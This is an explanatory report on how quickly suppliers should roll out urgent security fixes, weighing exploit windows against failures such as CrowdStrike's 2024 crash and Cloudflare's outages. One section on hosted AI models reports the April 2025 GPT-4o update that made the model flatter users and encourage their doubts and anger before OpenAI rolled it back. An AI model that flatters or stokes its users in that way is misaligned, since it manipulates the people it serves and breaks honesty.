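# Rollout speed versus bake time for urgent security and safety fixes

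## How an urgent fix reaches a fleet

An urgent fix is a change to software already in use, meant to close a security hole or stop a harmful behaviour that people are exploiting or may soon exploit. The supplier has to decide how fast to send it out. Sending it to every machine within minutes shuts attackers out everywhere at once, but fixes written in a hurry sometimes have faults, and a faulty one sent that fast can break every machine just as quickly. Security companies, cloud providers and, more recently, developers of AI models have all had to decide how long to wait, and they have not all made the same choice.

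A *fleet* is the group of machines that take updates from one supplier. Examples include the laptops and servers that run one company's antivirus program, and a cloud provider's own servers. The word also covers the running copies of an AI model. A developer such as OpenAI loads the same model onto many servers, and everyone who uses it through a website or an app is using one of those copies.

Usually, an engineer writes a change and a colleague reviews it. Automated tools then build it into a package, test it, and sign it cryptographically so that each machine can check where the package came from. The supplier puts the package on its distribution servers. A small program on each machine in the fleet downloads and installs it, and often sends back reports of crashes and errors. When the supplier also runs the machines, as with a cloud service or a hosted AI model, the supplier replaces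 the software and users install nothing.

### One fix in three steps

Suppose a supplier has a fleet of one million machines, and attackers have begun to break in through a hole in its program. Engineers write a fix, and it passes the first check, a lab test. The supplier sends it to 1% of the fleet, or 10,000 machines, and waits four hours. At the second check, those machines are crashing no more often than the 990,000 that still run the old version, so the supplier extends the fix to 10% of the fleet and waits another twelve hours. After a third check, the supplier sends it to the rest of the fleet.

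Engineers call this a *staged rollout*, a release to growing shares of a fleet with a check before each increase. The first 10,000 machines are the *canary*, the group used to detect problems early. The four hours and the twelve hours are *bake times*, during which the supplier keeps the change running at one stage and watches it. If a check fails, the supplier stops the rollout and performs a *rollback*, which returns the machines to the previous version. A rollback helps only machines that can still receive it, so someone may have to manually repair a computer that crashes every time it starts.

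Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, calculates how much a canary limits the damage from a bad release. If a release makes 20% of the requests it handles fail, deploying it everywhere fails 20% of all requests, while deploying it to a canary that handles 5% of the traffic fails 1% of all requests. This assumes that engineers notice the fault equally fast in both cases, which is hard to ensure because errors in a small canary barely change the error count for the whole fleet. Amazon's engineers therefore set separate alarms on the canary's own errors.

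### The two clocks

After a fix is ready, attackers can still exploit the hole on any unpatched machine, and the time they have to do so is the *exploit window*. In the example, 990,000 machines stay vulnerable for four hours and 900,000 for twelve hours more, a total of 14.76 million machine-hours of exposure that an instant release to the whole fleet would have avoided.

The supplier also has a reason to wait, because a fault in the fix can take time to show. Some faults crash a machine at once, but others build up or appear only under the Monday morning load. Suppose the fix leaks memory, and each machine crashes six hours after installing it. If the supplier had sent it to the whole fleet at once, a million machines would crash together, which is a *synchronized failure*. On the staged schedule, the four-hour check misses the fault and the fix reaches 100,000 machines. Two hours later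 the canary machines start to crash, and the supplier has four hours to roll back the other 90,000 before they crash too. With ten minutes at each stage, the whole fleet would have had the bad fix long before the first crash.

Published definitions of bake time use this second clock. AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud business, defines it as the period after each stage when the release system keeps monitoring alarms for "slow burning" harm before moving on. The definition comes from an article on its release practice that it attached to comments for the US standards agency NIST. Microsoft's guidance for software teams defines bake time as the time a release runs in one "ring", or stage, before the next ring gets it.

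A typical Amazon release waits at least one hour after reaching the first server or similar small unit, twelve hours after the first region, and two to four hours after each later group of regions. The full rollout takes four or five business days. The system also waits for a minimum amount of use, for example 100 requests of a given kind, because time alone doesn't test the new code if nobody uses it. Microsoft's guidance suggests that 24 hours will expose most hidden bugs, provided the period includes a peak in use.

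Amazon puts the long wait early and shortens later ones as confidence grows, while Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises lengthening bake times from group to group to cover more time zones and usage patterns. Amazon's order looks better for an urgent fix. Swapping the two waits in the example, so that the canary runs for twelve hours and the 10% stage for four, would raise exposure by only about 5%, to 15.48 million machine-hours, and the memory leak would appear while just 10,000 machines have it.

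Both companies also allow faster releases in emergencies, but Amazon's rules are stricter. AWS says a team may cut the bake time in extremely rare cases, such as a security fix, but the change still goes through every stage. The company's most senior engineers must review the code and the claim of urgency, the team releases only the most minimal changes, and people watch the release as it happens. Microsoft's guidance allows a *fast path*, a release channel that skips some or all of the usual stages, depending on the severity of the bug. A fix for the most severe bugs may skip the rings and go straight to the affected part of the service. A fix for the next grade down must first run in the innermost ring, among Microsoft's own staff, and a fix for anything milder must pass through every ring.

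An urgent fix can go straight to one affected part of a service without changing the rest of the fleet. Microsoft says its engineers can also change all of Azure, its cloud platform, simultaneously to deal with "an extremely critical vulnerability", though it calls such exceptions very rare. It generally advises deciding in advance who may approve a shortcut and on what grounds, and using the release period to run any tests there was no time to run first.

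### Code and content

The fixes described so far are code updates, which install a new version of a program. A *content update* gives an existing program new data or rules to read, such as the signature of a new virus or a changed setting. For years, two large suppliers released their code in stages but routinely used the fast path for content, sending much of it to everyone at once.

On 19 July 2024, a content update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines around the world. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how the company had released new detection content and new versions of its program, which watches customers' computers for intruders. A new version went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and only then to customers in general, who could choose to stay one or two versions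 behind. New detection content had no such stages. CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 content updates a day, and "the updates were distributed to all customers in one session", its executive Adam Meyers said at a hearing in Congress, as reported by IT Brew (2024).

Nobody at that hearing asked Meyers why the company had not treated content as code, and CrowdStrike did not answer when The Record asked later. The review mostly explains why. The content was a file of fields and values, "not code or a kernel driver" (the kernel is the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine). The program that read the file had already been through staged testing, and its engineers had built it to handle bad input. A separate tool checked each file before publication. Four earlier updates of the same type, in March and April 2024, had caused no trouble.

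Meyers (2024) explained in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* that CrowdStrike changed its code less often and sent new configurations rapidly to keep up with evolving threats. Long bake times are hard to fit in at ten or more updates a day. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, which would leave less than two and a half hours for each of ten daily updates.

The weak point in this reasoning is that new data can make an old program run code that has never been run before. In its account of Azure, Microsoft says that configuration changes usually do less damage than code changes, but that any of them can trigger a dormant fault. By 2020, Amazon was already putting configuration through the same safeguards as code. Releasing content through an instant channel was therefore a choice, and some of the largest suppliers had decided against it.

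Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large number of websites, was the other supplier with a split system. It released software first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, but its configuration changes reached 90% of its servers within seconds. After two outages late in 2025, Cloudflare conceded in *Code Orange* (2025) that near-instant change is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". By spring 2026 it had moved most of its internal configuration changes to gradual release with automatic rollback. CrowdStrike has made a similar move. "We are now treating the content updates as code", Meyers said, as quoted in CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*.

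### What a developer can change in a hosted AI model

The developer of a hosted AI model can change its behaviour for every user in at least four ways. The times below are rough. Dated public cases give some support for the rows on system prompts and model weights, while the rows on classifiers and tools are estimates based on how such systems generally work.

| Part | What it is | Time to prepare a change | Time to deploy it |
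|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before every conversation | Minutes to write, up to weeks to test | Minutes to hours |
| Safety classifier | A separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful | Minutes to adjust its threshold, days or more to retrain it | Minutes for a threshold, hours or more for a new classifier |
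| Access to tools | The model's permission to search the web, run code or act in other programs | Minutes to switch a tool off, longer to narrow its use | Minutes |
| Model weights | The numbers, learned in training, that determine the model's output | Weeks or more | A day or more |

A system prompt is a few lines of text, so a change is quick to write, but testing it can take much longer. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to make its coding assistant, Claude Code, less wordy. According to InfoQ (2026), the instruction limited final responses to 100 words and had shown no sign of harm in weeks of internal testing. Wider tests later showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

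New weights take the longest to prepare, because the developer has to train the model further and then evaluate the result. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, notes that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch about a year earlier, or one every few months. Deployment is much quicker. OpenAI released one of those updates, which made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger, on 25 April 2025 and began to roll it back on 28 April (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). On 29 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish with paying users later that day (reproduced in Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025). The older weights already existed, so the day or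 so that the rollback took was purely the time needed to swap them in.

Developers can also work on one behaviour through several of these parts. After the rollback, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised changes to both training and system prompts for a product that 500 million people used each week.

These two changes, though not urgent fixes, suggest how long it can take to detect harm from a change to an AI model. A crash sets off an alarm within minutes, but a model that flatters its users or writes slightly worse code keeps answering without setting one off. The two changes stayed in place for three and four days before the developers began to withdraw them. A developer who replaces a system prompt within an hour may need days to learn whether the new one does harm.

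Fleet operators take three broad positions on urgent fixes. Some favor sending the fix to every machine at once, because each hour of waiting leaves machines open to attackers who are already at work. Others favor staging every change, however urgent, because a bad fix sent to the whole fleet can do more damage than the attack it was meant to stop. A third group favors setting the delay case by case, weighing the harm attackers are likely to do during the wait against the harm a bad fix would do if released without delay.

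## The case for sending the fix to everyone at once

People who favor sending an urgent fix to the whole fleet at once make four claims. Attackers start using a new hole within hours. Every machine waiting for a later stage stays exposed. The fix itself shows attackers where the hole was. And customers buy security products for speed, so a supplier that holds a fix back is withholding part of what they paid for. Good evidence supports each claim, although the most quoted statistics on attackers' speed are weaker than they look.

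### Attacks within hours

The clearest recent example is React2Shell, a flaw in React Server Components, which is part of a popular toolkit for building websites. The React team disclosed it on 3 December 2025. An attacker could run code on a vulnerable server with one specially written web request and no password. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes scanning and attempted break-ins within hours of the disclosure. Amazon's security staff saw several China-linked groups attack just as quickly, according to Paganini (2025), in *AWS*.

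Mechler and Lister (2026) write in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that Google saw attackers installing cryptocurrency miners within about 48 hours of the disclosure. This is a little longer than Cloudflare's figure, but the two accounts don't conflict, because Cloudflare counted attempts, while Google saw attackers already using successful break-ins.

Cloudflare's blocking rules for React2Shell matched 582 million requests between 3 and 11 December, with a peak of 12.7 million in one hour. That total overstates the attacks, because several of the ten most common tools behind the requests carried the names of security teams or commercial scanners, which were probably looking for vulnerable sites to protect them. Still, with that much scanning, a vulnerable server was unlikely to go unnoticed.

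A staged rollout looks slow by comparison. An ordinary Amazon release takes four or five business days, so a fix for a vulnerability like React2Shell would still have been rolling out across regions when attackers began installing cryptocurrency miners. Even the quicker schedule in the million-machine example would have left 900,000 machines waiting sixteen hours for the fix.

A late fix also doesn't remove attackers who have already broken in. If they enter a machine in the third hour of a staged rollout, they can still be there after the fix arrives in the sixteenth. In *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell*, which describes a real case for Japan's computer emergency response team, Kino and Yano (2026) advise checking for an existing compromise as well as applying the patch, since a defaced web page may be only the visible part of the damage.

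Criminals also move faster once they are in. Groups that specialize in breaking in often pass their access to a partner, who then carries out a bigger attack such as ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, reports that the median time before that handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the group that breaks in now often installs its partner's malware straight away. A security team that found a break-in within four hours could usually have acted before the handover in 2022, but almost never in 2025.

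### What the timing figures measure

The best-known statistic on attackers' speed is Mandiant's estimate that the mean time to exploit has fallen to minus seven days. Kutscher takes this to mean that attackers routinely exploit holes before a patch exists. On that reading, the time to exploit runs from the patch's release to the first known attack, so it is negative when the attack comes first.

A supplier can't work out from a mean of this kind how long it has once a fix is public, because very different attack timings can give the same mean. Suppose attackers exploited one vulnerability 160 days before its fix came out, and nine others ten days after theirs. The mean is (−160 + 9 × 10) / 10, or minus seven days, yet in nine of the ten cases the supplier had ten days to stage the fix. The mean would be the same if attackers had exploited every vulnerability a week before its fix came out.

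The negative mean does show that attackers were exploiting some holes before the fix came out, perhaps long before. No rollout could have prevented those early attacks, but a fast one could still have protected machines that attackers had not reached. An instant release is most valuable for these holes, because a working attack already exists when the fix comes out. How much harm an extra hour of delay does depends on how widely attackers are using the hole. Kutscher discusses the figure in relation to espionage groups, which tend to choose their victims, so the average machine may be in little danger until other attackers learn of the hole.

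*State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, Garrity's company, found 884 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited 28.96% of them on or before the day they were listed in CVE, the public catalog of software flaws, up from 23.6% for 2024. Because this figure is a share, one very old case can't distort it.

Garrity uses a flaw's CVE publication date as a rough guide to when defenders learn of it, though he told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that the reality is more complex. The fix may come out on a different date, and Garrity notes that a flaw exploited on the day of publication isn't always a *zero-day*, meaning one that attackers use before the supplier has a fix. For the other 71%, or about 628 flaws, the first known attack came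 after publication. He also found the overall timing "highly consistent" with 2024, which is hard to reconcile with claims of a sudden collapse.

The newer figures are mixed. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share of vulnerabilities exploited on or before publication fell to 23.43% of 495 in the first half of 2026. But the median time from publication to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws had grown sharply.

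Eighty days may overstate the time available for a staged rollout, because VulnCheck's list is broad and includes many add-ons for the website software WordPress. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a shorter catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, most of them serious and widespread. It added 245 in 2025, compared with VulnCheck's 884. *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, gives a median of 5.0 days from a vulnerability's publication to its addition to CISA's catalog, down from 8.5 the year before. A few slow cases pulled the mean up to 28.5 days.

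The vulnerabilities in CISA's catalog are closer to the kind that call for an urgent fix, and they can be listed well after the first attack. A supplier could reasonably plan for attacks within days and treat attacks within hours, as with React2Shell, as a realistic bad case. An ordinary rollout of four or five days is too slow even if attackers don't always get there first.

### What a fix reveals to attackers

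Attackers can learn about a security hole from its fix. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues used this to argue against staggered distribution. Programmers often repair a hole by adding a check that rejects dangerous input. An attacker who compares the old and new versions can find the added check, which shows where the old version is weak and what kind of input it mishandles. The attacker could then try to exploit that weakness on machines still waiting for the fix.

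The researchers automated the comparison and the search for a harmful input, then tested this on five Microsoft programs with recent patches. They produced an attack for all five, usually within a few minutes and in the fastest case in under 30 seconds. For some of the holes, they knew of no previously published attack. The method covered only holes that programmers fix by adding a check, and no single version of the analysis worked on all five programs.

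Brumley and colleagues compared those minutes with the pace of Windows Update. Gkantsidis and colleagues had earlier found that it took about 24 hours for 80% of computers, counted by IP address, just to check for a new patch. Slammer, a fast worm, had infected most vulnerable machines within minutes. Brumley and colleagues concluded that "those who have received a patch should be considered armed with an exploit" and could attack most of the other computers before the patch reached them.

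Microsoft staggered its downloads to avoid traffic spikes, not as a canary, but the paper's argument also applies to canaries because an attacker needs only one copy of the fix. If a supplier picks 1% of its fleet at random as the canary, an attacker with 100 ordinary subscriptions has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of having at least one machine in it. The supplier can avoid this by running the first stage on its own staff's machines, but only until the first customers get the fix.

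Brumley and colleagues discussed three ways to take away the early recipients' advantage:

- The supplier could disguise the change by altering much more of the program than necessary. This is cheap, but a better comparison tool may see through it, and the extra changes must not slow the program down.
- It could send the patch to everyone in encrypted form and later broadcast a short key, so that all machines can install it together. Machines that are offline still miss the key, and everyone else has to wait for a fix they already hold, which is awkward if some attackers know about the hole.
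- It could have machines pass the patch to one another, which may be faster than downloading it from central servers. Offline machines are again a problem, and the researchers were unsure whether the method would be fast enough.

Encryption and faster distribution both give up the benefit of a canary group. If a million machines unlock a patch in the same minute, a fault in it hits all of them at once. A supplier could let a canary group unlock the patch first, but then an attacker in that group could also read it first.

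In *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), the security company Errata Security objected that an "exploit" in the paper by Brumley and colleagues was not a working exploit, and that they had automated only one of many steps, and only in certain cases. The objection is fair about the definition. Brumley and colleagues counted any input that made the old program break a stated safety rule, and three of their five attacks at first only crashed the program. Taking control of it required repeated attempts.

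The objection matters less to the case for sending the fix to everyone at once. Errata Security itself pointed out that hackers had been working backwards from patches for a while. If skilled people can do the remaining steps by hand, staging still gives them a head start on machines that have to wait for the fix, though the work takes them hours or days instead of minutes.

### Whether AI has shortened this step

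AI models that can read and write code might take over some of the work the 2008 method left to people. The telecoms company Verizon, which publishes a large yearly study of data breaches, states in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that attackers use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities sooner, cutting the time for defense "from months to mere hours". Mechler and Lister also believe attackers increasingly use AI to find unpatched software quickly. However, finding an unpatched server is a different task from working out an attack from a patch, and either could get faster without the other.

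Mandiant's investigators saw less of a change. Kutscher writes that they do not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organizational failures. Verizon's study also uses 2025 data, which predates the latest models.

IT Brew's *By the numbers* (2026) reports that attackers used generative AI in 32% of the exploit-related compromises in Verizon's study. It also mentions that Verizon got misuse data from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. If the percentage comes from those data, it describes attackers who were already using an AI model and can't be applied to attackers in general.

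Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with the help of AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws in the first half of 2026. He calls the effect of AI so far "real but modest". His data end in the middle of 2026, and he leaves open whether the rate will rise as more capable models become widely available. The data also concern the discovery of new flaws, and none of these counts measures the time from a published fix to an AI-assisted attack.

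The evidence that AI has cut this step to hours is therefore indirect, but that may not matter much to a supplier deciding how long to stage a fix. Brumley and colleagues used the tools of 2008 to automate part of the work so that it took minutes, and they argued that defenders should err on the side of overestimating attackers. Planning for an attack within hours of release seems prudent whether or not AI models have made such attacks common.

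### Customers who take weeks to install a fix

The main objection to all this is that suppliers' delays are tiny compared with their customers'. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026) reports that the more than 13,000 organizations in Verizon's 2026 study had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalog, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, far longer than the three days that a 2026 CISA directive recommends for the most dangerous vulnerabilities.

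"Not fully fixed" includes holes that an organization has fixed on most of its machines. *Patches take weeks, exploits take hours* (2026), a summary of the Verizon study by the security vendor Zafran, reports that the share left entirely unfixed rose from 12% to 16%. That would leave about 58% partly fixed.

Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives a median of only nine days. He works for Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion records. His figure appears to describe single instances (one hole on one machine), while Verizon's 43 days seem to run until an organization has fixed the hole everywhere. Even in Abbasi's data, 35% of instances were still open four weeks after CISA listed the hole.

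Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon blames slow patching on the growing number of vulnerabilities, so laziness is probably not the reason. Abbasi counted 527 million instances of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, nearly eight times as many as four years earlier. IT Brew reported that Alex Pinto, the Verizon study's lead author, said at a presentation, "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore. It's impossible."

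The sixteen hours of the example rollout add less than 2% to the median of 43 days. The effect on a whole fleet may also be small. Even at their best, organizations fix 30% to 40% of instances in the first week after detecting them. If 35% of machines installed the fix at an even pace over that week, only about 3% would do so in the first sixteen hours. Staging would not immediately affect the other 97%, because their owners would not have installed the fix by then anyway.

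The objection is strong for software that customers update by hand, but even there some customers move faster than the average. Abbasi describes a minority of organizations that fix dangerous vulnerabilities days or weeks before CISA lists them. A staged release would mainly delay customers like these, since those who were going to take six weeks would hardly notice.

With automatic content updates, the customer has nothing to install, so the supplier's delay is the whole delay. CrowdStrike's detection content, for example, went to every customer at once. Cloudflare handled React2Shell in much the same way, adding rules to its web filter that blocked by default for both free and paying customers. An extra sixteen hours would have left those customers without the rules during the first wave of attacks.

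Slow patching strengthens the case for fast content updates. If a website's owner will need 43 days to install the real fix, a filter that blocks the attack on the first day protects the site for the other 42. Mechler and Lister similarly advise organizations not to wait for patches to be tested before they act, and to use automatic defenses such as web filters to stop attacks at the edge of the network. Customers also pay security companies for speed, because a list of viruses is worth much less when it is a week old.

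Cloudflare's experience also shows the limits of such a filter. The company had to add another rule for attacks that got around the original one, and it warned customers that filtering was no substitute for patching, so website owners still had to install the fix. Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a change Cloudflare made during the same emergency caused an outage.

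## The case that no fix is too urgent to stage

Outages like that one are the main evidence for staging every fix, however urgent. A channel that reaches every machine in seconds can break them all before anyone has seen the first error. People who hold this view also distrust decisions made in an emergency, when engineers have the least time to check their work. Amazon's rules come close to this position, since even an urgent security fix there goes through every stage. Representative Eric Swalwell stated the principle when Congress questioned CrowdStrike about its 2024 outage, saying "Speed cannot come at the cost of operability", according to the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025).

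The argument rests mostly on four failures, one at CrowdStrike and three at Cloudflare. Only one happened while the company was responding to an emergency, so they support staging routine changes more strongly than staging every urgent one.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike calls its program on a customer's computer a sensor. *Sensor Content* is the detection material built into each version of the sensor, so it is released in stages along with that version. *Rapid Response Content* updates went to every sensor at once. The crash came from a mistake in Sensor Content that only Rapid Response Content could expose.

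In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of its sensor with a new template for detecting attacks through named pipes, a Windows feature that lets programs pass data between them. A template is code that lists the fields a detection rule can test. Once the template is on customers' machines, CrowdStrike's staff can write rules by filling in the fields and send them out as Rapid Response Content. This template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

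The mismatch did no harm for nearly five months because of how CrowdStrike had filled in the last field. Every rule in its twelve automated test cases had a wildcard there, meaning that any value would do, so the sensor never had to look for the missing value. The first rules sent to customers, in March and April, had the same wildcard. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which asked for a particular value in field 21. The failure then took four steps:

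1. CrowdStrike's validator, the tool that checks content before release, compared the new rules with the template's definition. The definition listed 21 fields, so the rules passed.
2. At 04:09 UTC CrowdStrike sent the file to Windows machines running the February version or a later one.
3. The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity between programs, the sensor tried to read the 21st value in a list of 20. It read past the end of the list, an error called an out-of-bounds read, and found an address that didn't point to valid memory.
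4. The sensor was running in the kernel, so the error crashed Windows itself.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. The withdrawal protected machines that came online later but did little for those that had already crashed. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes machines stuck in a loop of restarts.

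At first someone had to go to each computer, restart it and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike then produced a USB disk that deleted the file automatically, and on 22 July it introduced a method that worked without anyone at the machine. Representative Ezell of Mississippi told the hearing that rural offices could have waited days for the right technician. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after a release that had lasted little more than an hour. That is close to a full recovery, because the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

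Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Those were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals canceled surgeries, and some emergency call centers lost their systems.

The usual figure for the cost, $5.4 billion, comes from *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), which the insurance specialist Parametrix published five days after the crash. It is a modeled estimate of direct losses at the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix puts the average loss at $44 million per company, which must mean per affected company, since the total would then cover about 123 companies, a quarter of the 500. The average ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines.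 The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* breaks the same estimate down by sector, with health care losing the most, at $1.94 billion. The total leaves out smaller companies, public agencies, organizations abroad and stranded passengers, so the full cost was probably higher.

Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the losses. Other estimates reported by Gorelick (2024), from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the risk modeler CyberCube, also implied that most of the damage was uninsured. When Representative Timmons asked Meyers how CrowdStrike would make the victims whole, Meyers talked about getting customers back online and did not mention compensation. If customers bear most of the cost of a bad fix, a supplier that considers only its own losses will stage too little.

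Most of the technical account comes from CrowdStrike. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a competitor, told TechTarget that he didn't think CrowdStrike was being "100% transparent". The explanation of the crash is better supported than that suggests, because CrowdStrike published the state of a crashed machine's memory and Microsoft had already published its own crash analysis. Outsiders have less evidence about why CrowdStrike had never staged this content.

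The file's purpose suggests that it was not urgent. CrowdStrike wrote in its first review that it sent the file "as part of regular operations", to gather telemetry (data from customers' machines) on possible new attack techniques. Meyers told Congress that the release was a "longstanding, routine process". The company's timeline also shows no new rule for this template between 24 April and 19 July. If CrowdStrike could go almost three months without adding one, it could probably have spent another day trying the new rules on a small group. The rules went to everyone at once because CrowdStrike exempted all Rapid Response Content from staging, whether or not a particular item was urgent.

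### Cloudflare, July 2019

Cloudflare had made a similar mistake five years earlier. On 2 July 2019, an engineer released what the company called a minor change to its web application firewall, the filter it later used against React2Shell. The change was to the rules for detecting cross-site scripting, an attack that plants hostile code in a web page. Processor use across Cloudflare's network rose to nearly 100%, and visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages for 27 minutes.

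Graham-Cumming (2019), who wrote the firewall's original code, explains what went wrong in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*. The new rule contained a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to look for. Part of the pattern matched any text, then any text again, then an equals sign. A program can divide the same characters between the two "any text" parts in many ways, and Cloudflare's tried them one after another. A simplified version of the pattern takes 23 steps to match "x=x", but 555 steps if twenty x's follow the equals sign. A safeguard might have limited the damage, but engineers had accidentally removed it some weeks before while trying to reduce the firewall's use of processing power.

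A colleague had approved the rule, and it had passed automated tests. The tests checked whether the firewall blocked the right requests but didn't measure how much processing power it used. Cloudflare then sent the rule worldwide through Quicksilver, its system for distributing settings, which typically reached every machine in under 2.3 seconds.

Cloudflare had good reasons for this channel. Researchers often publish a working attack soon after a vulnerability becomes known so that website owners can test their systems, but attackers can use it too. In May 2019 Cloudflare had used the channel to protect customers against a serious vulnerability in Microsoft SharePoint, and it saw a huge spike in attempted attacks soon after the public announcements. Its firewall team also handled 476 rule changes in the 60 days before the outage, about one every three hours. Cloudflare would have had to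 work differently to put each change through a software release process that took hours or days.

But unlike the SharePoint rule, the July rule would have protected no one that day even if it had worked. Cloudflare was releasing it in "simulate" mode, in which a rule examines real traffic without blocking anything, so that engineers can measure its errors. Graham-Cumming lists among the causes that the company's procedure let "a non-emergency rule change" go to the whole network without stages. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), an outside engineer's reading of the same account, adds that firewall changes could only go out globally, which made the damage wider.

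The bad rule also reduced the protection it was meant to improve. To stop the outage, Cloudflare switched the firewall off worldwide at 14:07 and didn't switch it back on until 14:52. For those 45 minutes, customers relied on Cloudflare's other defenses.

### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare had its worst outage since that one. The company uses a machine-learning model to judge whether a request comes from a person or a bot, and the model relies on a file that lists the traits to check. A database query produced a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each one to its whole network. It considered frequent, rapid release "critical" because attackers change their tactics quickly (Cloudflare, 2025).

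That morning, engineers were changing the permissions on the database. The query didn't specify which part of the database to search, so it returned many traits more than once when the new permissions made more of the database visible. The program reading the file had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60. It failed when the duplicates pushed the new file past 200. Errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC. Cloudflare sent out a good file at 14:30, and everything was working again at 17:06.

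Staging a change to one component offers little protection if that component's output goes everywhere at once. Cloudflare was making the permission change gradually, one part of the database at a time, but any part that already had the change could produce a bad file, and every bad file went to the whole network. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose. Each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database ran the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

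Nobody had looked at this file before it went out, let alone judged it urgent. An automatic process produced up to 288 such files a day and handled each one as though attackers had suddenly changed their behavior.

The third outage came on 5 December, during the response to React2Shell. To detect more of these attacks, Cloudflare wanted its firewall to examine up to one megabyte of each request instead of 128 kilobytes. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers released this change through the company's gradual system. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off through the global configuration system, which has no stages.

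Cloudflare turned it off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. Its engineers had used the switch before and followed the standard procedure, but they had never used it on a rule that runs a second set of rules. The program skipped the second set as intended, then failed when it couldn't find that set's results. The error had been in the code for many years. Between 08:47 and 09:12 UTC, the failure affected customers who were on an older version of Cloudflare's software and used its standard firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled.

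Cloudflare was rolling out the change that protected customers in stages, but to support that rollout it switched off a testing tool everywhere within seconds. On the day of the outage, the company said it did not need the tool at that time. But two weeks later, explaining both of that season's outages, it wrote of needing "to get ahead of the attackers who wanted to exploit the vulnerability". That fairly describes the wider response to React2Shell, but switching off the testing tool was much less urgent. Blocking rules for the attack were already in place, so staging the switch-off would only have delayed the extra coverage from the larger limit.

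### Seconds to spread, minutes to notice

In all three Cloudflare outages, the first alarm went off quickly: three minutes after the release in July 2019 and December 2025, and three minutes after customers saw errors in November 2025. But each change had reached the whole network within seconds or, in December, about a minute. Better alarms could have shortened these outages, but neither alarms nor human responders could have kept them small when changes spread this fast.

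A failure everywhere at once is also harder to repair than the same failure in one place. In 2019 Cloudflare's engineers couldn't log in to their control panel because it relied on a Cloudflare service that was down. They had to use a bypass that few of them had practiced. In November 2025 most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard to change their settings, because the login page used another service that had failed. CrowdStrike's customers all needed technicians in the same week. If the bad file had reached only 1% of the machines it crashed, CrowdStrike would have had 85,000 machines to repair, with its whole staff available and most customers still working. A complete failure therefore probably does more than a hundred times as much harm as a failure on 1% of machines.

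Some of that harm is to security itself. At the hearing, Representative Garbarino cited a CISA warning that criminals were using the CrowdStrike outage for phishing, sending fake messages to steal passwords or install malware.

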